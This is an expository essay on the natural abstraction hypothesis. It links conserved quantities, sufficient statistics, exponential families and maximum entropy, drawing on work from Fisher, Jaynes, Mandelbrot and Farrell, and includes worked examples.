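# Natural abstractions as conserved quantities and sufficient statistics

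## What the hypothesis says and the concepts it uses

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about where concepts come from and why different minds might share them. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has developed it since 2019. Its standard example is a box of gas containing some 10^23 molecules. A full description of the gas's state lists a position and a velocity for each molecule, but almost nothing on that list helps predict the gas an hour later. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box do help. A physicist can work out the temperature and pressure from these three numbers, and no feasible measurement of single molecules would improve the forecast.

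The reason is chaos, the rapid growth of small errors. The molecules can be modelled as frictionless billiard balls of radius R, standing in a line a distance L apart. If the first ball sets off with a small angular error Δθ, it reaches the second ball off-centre by about LΔθ, which sends that ball off course by about (L/2R)Δθ. Each further collision multiplies the error by L/2R again. For balls of radius 2.8 centimetres standing a metre apart, the factor is about 18, so an error of a millionth of a radian grows past a whole radian within five collisions. The small-angle formula and the forecast both break down a little before that. But collisions transfer energy between molecules without changing the total, so someone who knows the total to within 1 per cent now will still know it to within 1 per cent in an hour.

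The laws of motion are deterministic and reversible, so the later state still contains everything about the earlier one. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, a later post on the same example, explains how an observer's information can still become useless. A measurement gives the first few digits of each position and velocity. As the balls collide, unmeasured digits further and further back start to affect the large-scale motion. The observer ends up knowing how the measured digits relate to the unmeasured ones, which is of no use without knowing the unmeasured ones. Similarly, if a friend flips two coins in secret and reports only that they match, the listener learns something about the pair but nothing about either coin.

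The same post gives a numerical example, using a function chosen at random from all those with a million input bits and one output bit. Someone who knows all but 50 of the input bits has, on average, only about 10^-15 of a bit of information about the output. Nearly all functions are this sensitive to missing inputs, but the energy of the gas is a rare exception.

### The three parts of the hypothesis

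Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims in 2021. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away can be summarized in far fewer dimensions than the system has. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same summaries. A natural abstraction is a summary of this kind, which many different observers would come to use because it contains the information that is relevant far away.

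Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical. He expects theorems to provide much of the support for the third, though experiments would be needed to work out which theorems to look for.

The "far fewer" in the first claim does not follow from chaos alone, which guarantees only that some information disappears. A summary that dropped only ten million of 10^23 numbers would be useless. The evidence that real summaries are much smaller comes mostly from the success of science. A sled's speed down a hill could in principle depend on billions of variables, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen gets the same speed every time. Wentworth argues in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

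Wentworth cites how children learn words as evidence that people converge on the same concepts. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, he considers the ways of sorting images into "apple" and "not apple". If an image has a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such classifications, and picking out the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need one or two, so they must already have a short list of candidates for what a word could mean, and natural abstractions would explain what is on the list. This is decent evidence that humans share a stock of candidate concepts, but weaker evidence about other kinds of mind, since babies also share a brain design.

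*Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023), a detailed review of Wentworth's programme, breaks the convergence claim into smaller ones. Minds can converge without every mind having every concept. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but acquires it from very few examples once snow falls. The review also identifies an easily missed requirement, that the shared concepts be roughly discrete. An observer could track a wheel's speed and its temperature, or some weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights gives a continuous family of possible concepts. If each mind used an arbitrary weighting, they would all be using information that matters far away but still not share concepts.

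Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, took up the question because people care about things like trees and other people, and describe their wishes in those terms. If an AI system's concepts matched ours, researchers could hope to find "tree" or "person" inside a neural network and build a goal out of it. If they did not match, Lang, Chan and Jenner note, more effort should go into making AI systems use human concepts. Even a match would leave much of the alignment problem unsolved. In a comment on *The natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), a survey of the evidence, Wentworth gave a probability of at least 85 per cent that the things humans care about are natural abstractions, but was less sure that human values themselves are. A research group that works on algorithmic theories of abstraction writes in *Convergence of abstractions* that pointing an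 optimiser at a learned representation of human values might be a key stage in a plan for safety, but would fall far short of a full plan.

### The first definition

In *What is Abstraction?* (2019), Wentworth first defined an abstract model as one that discards detail from a concrete model but still answers some set of questions, or "queries", correctly. For example, a street map of New York leaves out the potholes and building fronts but still gives the shortest route from Times Square to Central Park. He saw that this definition is too broad. If one may choose the queries after seeing the map, anything is a map of anything, since one can pick the questions it happens to answer.

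His repair, which he set out in *Public Static* (2020), was to let distance choose the queries. Let X be the part of the world to summarise, such as the voltages in one corner of a computer chip. Let Z be the noisy variables close to X, through which X affects everything else. Any set of variables Y that overlaps neither X nor Z counts as far away. A function f(X) is then an abstraction of X if

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)] for every Y far from X.

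The left side is the forecast of Y given full knowledge of X, and the right side is the forecast given only the summary. The definition requires the two to be equal.

For example, let X be the faces of two dice, which gives 36 equally likely outcomes. Suppose a distant lamp Y lights with probability 0.9 if the faces add up to 8 or more, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The forecast P[Y | X] takes only two values over the 36 outcomes, so a summary that records only whether the sum is at least 8 loses no information about Y. Keeping both faces would also satisfy the equation, as f(X) = X always does. The interesting summary is therefore the smallest one, which comes from merging all the states of X that lead to the same forecast.

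On the chip, the summary of a component is its logical value. Readings of 0.01 and 0.02 volts both count as zero, and noise erases the difference within a few microns. Likewise, an astronomer predicting the sun's path can replace another star by its total mass, its momentum and the location of its centre of mass. Wentworth proves in *Public Static* that when the condition holds for many parts of a system at once, parts that are far apart are independent of one another given their summaries. Once the logical values of two distant components are known, learning the exact voltage in one doesn't help predict the exact voltage in the other.

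### A gear in a gearbox

Detailed information about the gas is lost over time. Wentworth's *Anatomy of a Gear* (2020) describes a similar loss over distance in a turning gear. Each atom's velocity has three components, so describing the velocities of n atoms takes 3n numbers, and a gram of iron contains about 10^22 atoms. The vibrations of neighbouring atoms are somewhat correlated, but the correlation fades over a short distance, so the vibrations in one small patch provide almost no information about those on the other side of the gear.

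The average velocity of the atoms in a patch is an exception. Adjusted for the patch's distance from the axle, it gives a good estimate of the gear's rotation speed. That speed is a single number calculated from 3n others, and it helps predict the average motion of every other patch and of the atoms in the next gear. Describing a solid object that can move freely takes a few more numbers, for its position, orientation and motion.

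How much to put in the summary depends on the question. Rotation speed does not determine the sound a gear makes when struck, which depends on the vibrations of its small parts. Chemists describe a well-mixed solution by a few concentrations, but when oil floats on water they need separate figures for each region. *Anatomy of a Gear* also includes a case where no small summary was available. Preindustrial smiths bought iron without reliable standards of composition, so "iron" from two suppliers could be quite different materials. A smith had to either know how each supplier made it or accept uneven results.

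### Information in bits

To turn "what matters at a distance" into a theorem one has to measure it, and the measures come from information theory. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

the average number of bits needed to describe its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since its outcome is usually no surprise. In the dice example, the two faces have 5.17 bits of entropy and the summary "8 or more" has 0.98.

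Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that knowing one variable saves in describing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X after one learns Y. Send a fair coin's result down a line that reports it wrongly one time in ten. Before the report, the receiver is missing 1 bit. Afterwards 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

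Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C if, for someone who already knows C, learning A gives no further information about B. In symbols, P[A,B | C] = P[A | C] P[B | C]. Suppose two people receive separate reports of the same fair coin flip, and each report has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The reports agree 82 per cent of the time and share 0.32 bits of information. For someone who has seen the coin, neither report helps to guess the other. The definition of abstraction requires X and Y to be conditionally independent given f(X).

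### Markov chains, blankets and conserved quantities

A Markov chain is a sequence of variables X₀, X₁, X₂, … in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. A rumour that passes along a row of people is a Markov chain if each person hears it only from the person before them. The third person may mishear the second, but cannot recover anything the second got wrong.

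The data processing inequality makes this exact: later steps cannot add information about the first variable, so I(X₀;X₂) ≤ I(X₀;X₁). The proof is short. The information that X₁ and X₂ together carry about X₀ can be split in two ways:

I(X₀;X₁) + I(X₀;X₂|X₁) = I(X₀;X₂) + I(X₀;X₁|X₂).

In a Markov chain the second term on the left is zero, because X₂ adds nothing about X₀ for someone who knows X₁. The second term on the right cannot be negative. So I(X₀;X₁) is at least as large as I(X₀;X₂).

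A conserved quantity is a function of the state whose value stays the same at every step. If two molecules with 3 and 5 units of energy collide and leave with 6 and 2, their separate energies change but the total stays at 8. Conservation also preserves information about the starting state. Suppose a chain's state is a pair of fair, independent bits, and at each step the first bit flips with probability 0.1 while the second stays the same. The information that later states hold about the starting state falls from 2 bits toward 1, because the first bit's starting value is gradually lost and the second's is kept.

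| Steps | From the noisy bit | From the conserved bit | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 1 | 1.531 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 1 | 1.320 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 1 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 1 | 1.008 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 |

After twenty steps, almost only the conserved bit remains. In this chain, the second bit is f(X₀), the summary that matters far away.

A row of people has an obvious order, but in the physical world influence spreads in all directions. Markov blankets provide an order in that case too. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side independent of those on the other. On a square grid where each cell interacts only with its four neighbours, those four cells form a blanket around the cell in the middle. The next ring out has eight cells and the one after that twelve, and each ring is also a blanket. Influence from the centre has to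 cross every ring, so the sequence of rings is a Markov chain and the inequality applies to it.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes the physical version as nested spheres in spacetime. Each sphere is a blanket that screens its inside from its outside, because nothing acts directly on anything distant. Blankets can have other shapes, and the choice can change the resulting abstraction. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined a house with one directional antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another that broadcasts the residents' heart rates. Blankets drawn outward along one beam would yield a different abstraction from blankets drawn along the other. "Far away" means the limit after many blankets, and this distance has no units because one can pack the spheres tightly or loosely.

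### The chain of claims

The argument from distance to symmetry has five steps. Wentworth proposed the first four in various forms between 2021 and 2022.

1. Only conserved information survives distance. This is the Telephone Theorem of August 2021, which takes its name from the children's game of whispering a message down a line. In the gas, the total energy gets through and the direction of any one molecule does not.

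2. Conserved quantities are sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a function of the data that keeps all the information in them about some unknown. Here the data are the present state of the gas and the unknown is its distant future.

3. A low-dimensional sufficient statistic forces an exponential family: distributions proportional to h(x) exp(f(θ)·T(x)), in which the data x and the parameter θ meet only through a fixed number of features T. Wentworth's result of July 2021 extends an older theorem of this type to sparse networks of variables. For the gas at a given temperature, the distribution is proportional to exp(−βE(x)), where E(x) is the energy of state x and β falls as the temperature rises.

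4. The limiting distribution has maximum entropy. Among all distributions over the states of the gas with the same average energy, the one just given has the largest entropy, so it assumes nothing beyond that average.

5. Conserved quantities correspond to symmetries, that is, to changes that leave the laws of a system as they were. In classical mechanics, energy conservation goes with the fact that the laws are the same today as yesterday.

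The last link comes from *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* (2023), a post by another author, who labels it a brainstorm. It contains the full equation, "sufficient statistics = conserved quantities = symmetries". Wentworth derives the exponential family from the small sufficient statistic (link 3). The post instead starts from maximum entropy, infers an exponential family, reads the sufficient statistics off that family, and then matches them with conserved quantities and symmetries. It therefore relies on link 4 from the start, whereas link 3 has its own proof, which does not use maximum entropy.

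## 1922 to 1957: sufficient statistics, exponential families and maximum entropy

The middle links of this chain use ideas that statisticians and physicists developed between 1922 and 1957. The work began with the question of whether a statistician loses anything useful by replacing a long table of measurements, which is too much to take in, with a few numbers such as an average.

Ronald Fisher, chief statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, called this ideal the Criterion of Sufficiency in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922). It requires that a statistic, which is any function of the data, "should summarise the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". Relevant information is whatever helps to estimate an unknown parameter θ. A statistic T is sufficient for θ if, given T, the distribution of every other statistic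 does not depend on θ.

Take ten flips of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ. If seven come up heads, they could have fallen in 120 orders, each with probability 1/120 given the count, whatever θ is. The order therefore adds no information about θ, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic. Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions*, describe a way to picture this. Someone who has lost the record but remembers the count can shuffle seven heads and three tails at random. The new record has the same distribution as the lost one and leads to the same estimate of θ.

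Fisher admitted that his definition is little help in finding T, since one has to guess a statistic and then compare it with infinitely many others. The factorisation test, which he also wrote down and which Jerzy Neyman studied further in the 1930s, avoids the guessing. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

p(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) h(x),

so that θ meets the data only through T. Any particular record of ten flips with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(10−k). The data enter this formula only through k, so k is sufficient, with h(x) = 1.

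### The posterior as the smallest summary

Bayesian statisticians describe what they know about θ by a probability distribution, called the prior before they see the data and the posterior afterwards. For them, T is sufficient if

P(θ | X) = P(θ | T(X)).

Someone who sees only the summary ends up with the same posterior as someone who sees all the data. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) notes that if θ has finitely many dimensions, requiring this for every prior is equivalent to the classical definition. The posteriors match because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by p(x | θ) and rescales the result to sum to 1, which cancels the factor h(x) in the factorisation. Suppose the coin's θ is either 0.5 or 0.8, with equal prior probability. Seven heads in ten flips raise the probability that θ is 0.8 to 0.63, whichever of the 120 possible orders they came in.

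The posterior is calculated from the data, so it is a statistic too. It is also sufficient, as long as the prior gives every value of θ some weight. To see this, rearrange Bayes's rule:

p(x | θ) = [P(θ | x) / P(θ)] · P(x).

The data enter the first factor only through the posterior, and the second factor does not involve θ, so the posterior is sufficient by the factorisation test. If T is any other sufficient statistic, then P(θ | X) = P(θ | T(X)), so one can compute the posterior from T alone. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, so the posterior is minimal. For the coin, the number of heads in the first five flips and the number in the last five are together sufficient but not minimal, because their sum is also sufficient and one cannot recover the two numbers from it.

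The posterior merges data sets that lead to the same beliefs about θ, just as the smallest summary of the two dice merged rolls that gave the same forecast for the lamp. The reading notes *Sufficient Statistics* use the term "predictive sufficiency" when the unknown is a future observation.

A minimal summary can still be large. A posterior is a curve over the possible values of θ, and describing it may take as many numbers as the data did. *KPD is a weak obstruction*, a post about how agents with limited memory could compress what they observe, points out that sufficiency alone does not solve the compression problem. One also needs to know when the curve has a short description.

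### Many readings, two totals

The normal distribution, or bell curve, is a case where it does. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the density of n independent readings is

−n log(σ√(2π)) − (Σxᵢ² − 2μ Σxᵢ + nμ²) / 2σ².

The data appear only as the sum Σxᵢ and the sum of squares Σxᵢ². For example, the samples (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7) both have a sum of 12 and a sum of squares of 62, so they are equally probable for every μ and σ and lead to the same conclusions about these parameters. Even a million readings reduce to two totals, and two laboratories can pool their results by adding their totals.

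Fisher gave an example of how a worse summary requires more data. σ can be estimated by averaging the sizes of the deviations from the mean instead of their squares. Both estimates approach the true value as the sample grows, but averaging the sizes takes 14 per cent more observations to reach the same accuracy.

All this assumes that the readings follow a bell curve. *Sufficient statistic paradox*, a short essay, warns that the mean and variance cannot be used to check that assumption. Checking it requires the individual readings, which are lost if only the two totals are kept.

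### The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

The normal distributions form an exponential family. Written out in full, the members of such a family are

p(x | θ) = h(x) exp(f(θ)·T(x)) / Z(θ).

Here T(x) is a list of k features, f(θ) is a list of k coefficients, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its coefficient and adding the results. Z(θ) makes the total probability 1. For the normal family, the features are x and x², with coefficients μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, has the formula θ^x e^(−θ) / x!. It fits the pattern with h(x) = 1/x!, the single feature x and the coefficient log θ.

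For n independent draws, the densities multiply, so the exponents add. Each feature is summed over the draws, giving totals such as ΣT(xᵢ), and there are k totals however large n is. Every exponential family therefore has a sufficient statistic of fixed size.

The converse is the surprising part. Georges Darmois published a version of it in 1935, and E. J. G. Pitman and Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, followed about a year later. Suppose that

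- the data are independent draws from the same distribution p(x | θ);
- the possible values of x are the same for every θ;
- p is smooth in x, and the summary T is a continuous function of the data;
- T consists of k numbers, and k stays fixed as n grows.

Then the distributions p(x | θ) form an exponential family with at most k features.

The smoothness condition varies. Pitman and Koopman assumed densities at least differentiable in both x and θ, according to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971). Dudley's lecture notes *Exponential families* (2013) give a version for k = 1 in which the densities need only be continuous. In that version, k needs to be smaller than n for only one sample size n.

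The proof starts with logarithms. Choose a reference value θ₀ and let φ_θ(x) = log p(x | θ) − log p(x | θ₀). Because the draws are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. By the factorisation test, the sum

φ_θ(x₁) + φ_θ(x₂) + … + φ_θ(xₙ)

depends on the data only through T, since the factor h(x) cancels.

Take the simplest case, with two draws and a summary T that is a single number. Pick another parameter value θ₁ and let A = φ_θ(x₁) + φ_θ(x₂) and B = φ_θ₁(x₁) + φ_θ₁(x₂). Both are functions of T. Suppose that A and B responded in different proportions to small changes in x₁ and x₂. Then one could solve for x₁ and x₂ from A and B, and so from T alone. But a continuous function cannot map a patch of the plane into a line without sending two different points to the same place. So the proportions must match:

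φ′_θ(x₁) / φ′_θ(x₂) = φ′_θ₁(x₁) / φ′_θ₁(x₂),

where the prime means the slope in x. It follows that the ratio φ′_θ(x) / φ′_θ₁(x) is the same at x₁ as at x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ could be any two points, the ratio does not depend on x at all. Call it a(θ). Integrating gives φ_θ(x) = a(θ) φ_θ₁(x) + b(θ), and so

p(x | θ) = p(x | θ₀) exp(a(θ) φ_θ₁(x) + b(θ)).

This is an exponential family with the single feature φ_θ₁. A full proof must also handle points where a slope is zero. If T consists of k numbers, then by the same reasoning every φ_θ is a combination of at most k fixed functions and a constant.

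### Why each condition is needed

In a distribution spread evenly over the interval from 0 to θ, the possible values depend on the parameter. The density of n readings is 1/θⁿ if all of them are below θ, and zero otherwise. If the readings are 2.1, 0.4 and 3.7, the density depends only on θ, the number of readings and whether θ is above 3.7. The largest reading is therefore sufficient for any n. But this is not an exponential family, because exponentials are never zero, so every member of such a family has the same possible values. The theorem's proof fails at its first step, which would need the logarithm of zero. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys, when stating the theorem in his *Theory of Probability*, left out the condition that the possible values must not depend on the parameter.

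The continuity condition rules out statistics that pack many readings into one number by alternating their digits, because this packing is not continuous. For example, 0.271 and 0.845 become 0.287415, from which both readings can be recovered. The method saves no digits, but it can pack a million readings into a single number. Without the continuity condition, every family would therefore have a one-number sufficient statistic, and "dimension" would mean nothing.

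Continuity does not quite rule out such tricks. Dudley mentions a 1964 result that some continuous functions pack many real numbers into one and are reversible except on a set of probability zero. His version of the theorem therefore requires the factorisation to hold at every point.

Dudley also shows that the possible values have to form one connected piece. Suppose each of two readings lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. Their sum then lies between 0 and 2, between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 6, depending on whether zero, one or two readings came from the upper interval. The sum therefore also determines that count, and Dudley constructs a family in which the sum is sufficient although the family needs two features.

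The packing trick works exactly for whole-number data, because the pair (a, b) can be stored as the single number 2^a 3^b. For discrete data, limiting a summary's number of dimensions therefore restricts nothing unless the summary must also meet some other condition.

### A family with no short summary

Lines drawn in random directions through a point one unit from a long wall hit the wall at positions that follow a Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + (x − m)²)), where m is the position on the wall nearest the point. Fisher used this distribution in 1922 to show that the average can be useless for estimating m. The average of 100 positions has the same distribution as a single position, because a few lines almost parallel to the wall hit it very far away. The median does work, with a standard error of about π/(2√n), or 0.16 for 100 positions.

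The median is not sufficient, however, and neither is any other summary of fixed size. As a function of m, the density of the whole sample is a constant divided by the product of the terms 1 + (xⱼ − m)². That product is a polynomial of degree 2n whose zeros are the complex numbers xⱼ ± √−1. So the likelihood curve determines all n readings, though not their order. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the sorted list of all the data.

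Most families formed by shifting a fixed curve along a line have the same problem. Pfanzagl (1972) proved in *Transformation Groups and Sufficient Statistics* that, under regularity conditions, the normal family is essentially the only such family with a continuous sufficient statistic that is a single number and shifts with the data.

Dropping independence changes the picture. Suppose n readings each follow a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with unknown width σ, but with a joint density proportional to

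σ^(−n) (1 + Σxᵢ²/σ²)^(−(n+1)/2).

Now the sum of squares is sufficient for σ, however many readings there are. If the readings were independent, no fixed-size summary would be sufficient. *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues on similar grounds that the theorem is less of an obstacle than it looks, because its proofs rely on a logarithm that suits only independent data. The parts of physical systems nearly always interact, which is why Wentworth needed his 2021 extension.

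The statistician Persi Diaconis saw a kind of paradox in the theorem. Statistics is useful only if it can reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers, yet this appears to require nature to follow very special laws. *Sufficient statistic paradox* reports two ways he suggested to resolve this. The summary may grow with the data, as long as it stays much smaller than the data, or it may be approximate, since the theorem doesn't cover summaries that keep almost all of the information. The second matters for natural abstractions because a summary such as the rotation speed of a gear is only approximately sufficient.

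Another option is to use a different kind of estimate. Gayen and Kumar study a heavy-tailed Student family for which the ordinary likelihood requires the entire sample. With a modified likelihood, the best estimates depend only on the sum and the sum of squares. These two totals are not sufficient in Fisher's sense, so reducing the sample to them loses some information.

### Jaynes and maximum entropy

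The physicist Edwin Jaynes arrived at exponential families from another direction, by asking which distribution to use when one knows only the averages of certain features. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed the one with the largest entropy, on the grounds that it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

One can find this distribution with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. Let h(x) be a base distribution, which is constant if no state is favoured at the start. The task is to maximise

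S(p) = −Σ p(x) log(p(x)/h(x)),

subject to the probabilities summing to 1 and each feature Tⱼ having the given average tⱼ. Add each constraint to S with its own multiplier, α for the first and λⱼ for the others, and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

−log(p(x)/h(x)) − 1 + α + λ·T(x) = 0.

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = h(x) exp(λ·T(x)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ h(x) exp(λ·T(x)).

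This is an exponential family again. The last step is to choose the λⱼ so that the averages come out right.

The distribution p has the maximum entropy because, for any distribution q with the same averages as p, S(p) − S(q) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)). The right-hand side is the relative entropy of q from p, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p.

Jaynes invented a problem about a die as a simple illustration (van Enk 2014, *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*). Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* includes the version from his 1962 lectures at Brandeis University. Someone has thrown a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. What probability should each face have on the next throw?

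The only feature is the number of spots k, so the probabilities are proportional to exp(λk). An average of 4.5 requires λ ≈ 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as likely as the one before.

| Face | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.347 |

This distribution has an entropy of 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. A die that showed only fours and fives, equally often, would also average 4.5, but its entropy would be 1 bit. Choosing that distribution would mean assuming, without evidence, that the other faces never come up.

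The table is a recommendation about what to believe, and the real die may behave differently. Jaynes accepted this, and considered the results the best estimates one could make from the information available, whether or not they agree with experiment. If they disagree, some other feature must matter too. *KPD is a weak obstruction* gives a historical example, in which such errors in the theory of thermal radiation led Max Planck to propose that energy comes in discrete amounts.

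For the gas, the feature is the energy. Maximum entropy does not explain why energy is the right quantity to fix, though the obvious candidate explanation is that energy is conserved.

Statisticians have long understood exponential families through both sufficiency and maximum entropy, as *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) notes, but the two arguments have different premises. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumes independent draws from a family of distributions with a sufficient statistic of fixed size, and proves that suitable features exist. Jaynes's maximum entropy argument doesn't require independent draws, but someone has to supply the features.

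### Any distribution can have maximum entropy

That freedom to choose the features can make a claim of maximum entropy empty. Take any distribution p that gives every state in a finite set a positive probability, such as the distribution of rolls of a loaded die that can still land on every face. Let the base distribution be uniform, and choose the single feature T(x) = log p(x). With λ = 1, Jaynes's formula gives exp(log p(x)), which is p(x). So p has the largest entropy of all distributions with the same average value of log p.

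The Cauchy distribution centred on zero can be obtained in much the same way, by maximising entropy for a fixed average of log(1 + x²). *KPD is a weak obstruction* claims that maximising ordinary entropy never produces heavy tails, but this holds only if one restricts the features, for example to powers of x. When the centre m is unknown, each value of m needs its own feature, log(1 + (x − m)²), and no finite list of features covers every m.

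The base distribution h is a second loophole. If we are allowed to choose h after seeing p, we can set h = p and use no features.

A claim of maximum entropy is informative only if the base distribution and a short list of features are fixed in advance. A hundred on-off switches have 2^100 joint states, so it takes about 10^30 numbers to specify an arbitrary distribution over them. If a hundred features chosen beforehand are enough, that is a strong claim about how the switches behave. If the list can grow to 10^30 features, or if someone can choose the features after seeing the distribution, every positive distribution counts as a maximum-entropy distribution.

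## 1962 to 1987: when conserved quantities are sufficient statistics

Jaynes's method needs someone to supply the features, and for the gas he supplied the energy. Benoit Mandelbrot, later famous for fractals, gave a statistical reason for that choice in *The Role of Sufficiency and of Estimation in Thermodynamics* (1962). He considered a body in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. Since Gibbs, physicists had described such a body by the canonical distribution, which is proportional to exp(−βE(x)), with β set by the temperature. Mandelbrot observed that these distributions form an exponential family, and that one can derive them by requiring the energy to be a sufficient statistic for the temperature.

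The unknown here is the temperature of the surroundings, and the data are the state of the body. In the canonical distribution, the only factor that contains both the state x and the inverse temperature β is exp(−βE(x)), so the energy E(x) is sufficient by the factorisation test. Two molecules with 3 and 5 units of energy give the same evidence about the temperature as two with 6 and 2. Uffink and van Lith-van Dis (1998), in *Thermodynamic uncertainty relations*, point out that knowing the exact position and velocity of every molecule would add nothing to what the energy already tells us about the temperature.

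### Deriving the canonical distribution

The converse is more useful, because it starts from sufficiency and ends with the exponential. Mandelbrot credited it to the physicist Leo Szilard, whose 1925 paper showed that, under regularity conditions, the canonical distribution is the only one with a single number as its sufficient statistic. This was ten years before Darmois published his version of the general theorem. Tisza and Quay, in *Statistical Thermodynamics* (1957), reduced the argument to three postulates:

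- The energy u of a body in contact with a heat reservoir has a probability density P(u | t), which depends on the reservoir's temperature t.
- Two isolated bodies of the same make and the same energy are equivalent, whatever reservoirs they were in contact with before.
- The energies of the parts of a body add up to its total energy, and are statistically independent.

Suppose that two bodies have been in contact with the same reservoir and together have energy u₁ + u₂. By the second postulate, once we know the total, the way it divides between the bodies tells us nothing more about t. The total is therefore sufficient for t. As in the proof of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, let φ₁(u) = log P₁(u | t) − log P₁(u | t₀) for a reference temperature t₀, and define φ₂ in the same way for the second body. Then

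φ₁(u₁) + φ₂(u₂) = ψ(u₁ + u₂)

for some function ψ. Adding a little energy to the first body changes the right-hand side by exactly as much as adding it to the second. So the slope of φ₁ at u₁ equals the slope of φ₂ at u₂. Since u₁ and u₂ could be any two energies, both slopes are the same constant, which depends only on t. It follows that each body's density has the form

P(u | t) = g(u) exp(−β(t)u) / Z(β).

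The general theorem shows only that some feature exists, but here the feature is the energy, because energies add. The derivation also shows that both bodies have the same slope β, which is why one number describes the temperature of both.

The factor g(u) depends on the body's makeup. In a microscopic theory it measures how many states have energy u, but Tisza and Quay obtain it without mentioning atoms.

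An isolated body has a definite energy and no reservoir, so its temperature needs a separate definition. Mandelbrot proposed treating it as an estimate of how hot the reservoir would have been if the body had come from one. Statisticians have several reasonable estimators, which give different values for small bodies. For a gas of N atoms with energy U, Uffink and van Lith-van Dis give the inverse temperature β as 3N/(2U) by maximum likelihood and (3N − 2)/(2U) by another standard formula. With ten atoms these are 15/U and 14/U, a difference of about 7 per cent. With 10^23 atoms, the difference is too small to measure. In *Temperature Fluctuation* (1989), Mandelbrot accepted the discrepancy for small systems as a real limit on how well their temperature is defined.

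The second postulate is the important premise for natural abstractions. Conservation of energy guarantees only that an isolated body keeps its energy. The postulate adds that nothing else from the body's past affects its behaviour.

### All the conserved functions together

In the same year, R. H. Farrell's *Representation of Invariant Measures* (1962) proved a theorem that directly connects conservation to sufficiency. The theorem applies to any fixed rule T that moves each state x to a new state T(x). A distribution over states is stationary if applying T leaves it unchanged, and the unknown parameter is which stationary distribution the state came from. Farrell showed that the functions T leaves unchanged are jointly sufficient for the set of all T's stationary distributions.

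The proof uses long-run averages. Let f be any bounded function of the state, such as one that equals 1 in some region and 0 elsewhere. Follow the path from x and average f along it:

f̄(x) = lim (1/n) [f(x) + f(T(x)) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹(x))].

The ergodic theorem, proved in the 1930s, guarantees that this limit exists with probability 1 under every stationary distribution. Starting one step later doesn't change a long-run average, so f̄ is conserved. The theorem also shows that f̄(x) is the expected value of f given the values of all the conserved functions at x. The formula for f̄ uses only f and T, so the distribution of the state given the conserved functions is the same whichever stationary distribution the state came from. The conserved functions therefore meet Fisher's definition of sufficiency.

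Farrell's rules are deterministic, but the same thing happens in a noisy chain. Suppose a chain has four states, A, B, C and D. From A it moves to B with probability 0.2, and from B to A with probability 0.4. From C it moves to D with probability 0.3, and from D to C with probability 0.1. Otherwise it stays where it is. The chain never crosses between the pairs {A, B} and {C, D}, so the pair it is in is a conserved quantity. Every other conserved function is a relabelling of the pair.

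If w is the probability that the chain is in the pair AB, the stationary distributions are as follows.

| State | Stationary probability | Probability given the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2w/3 | 2/3 |
| B | w/3 | 1/3 |
| C | (1 − w)/4 | 1/4 |
| D | 3(1 − w)/4 | 3/4 |

The last column does not contain w, so someone estimating w should note which pair the chain is in but can ignore which member of the pair.

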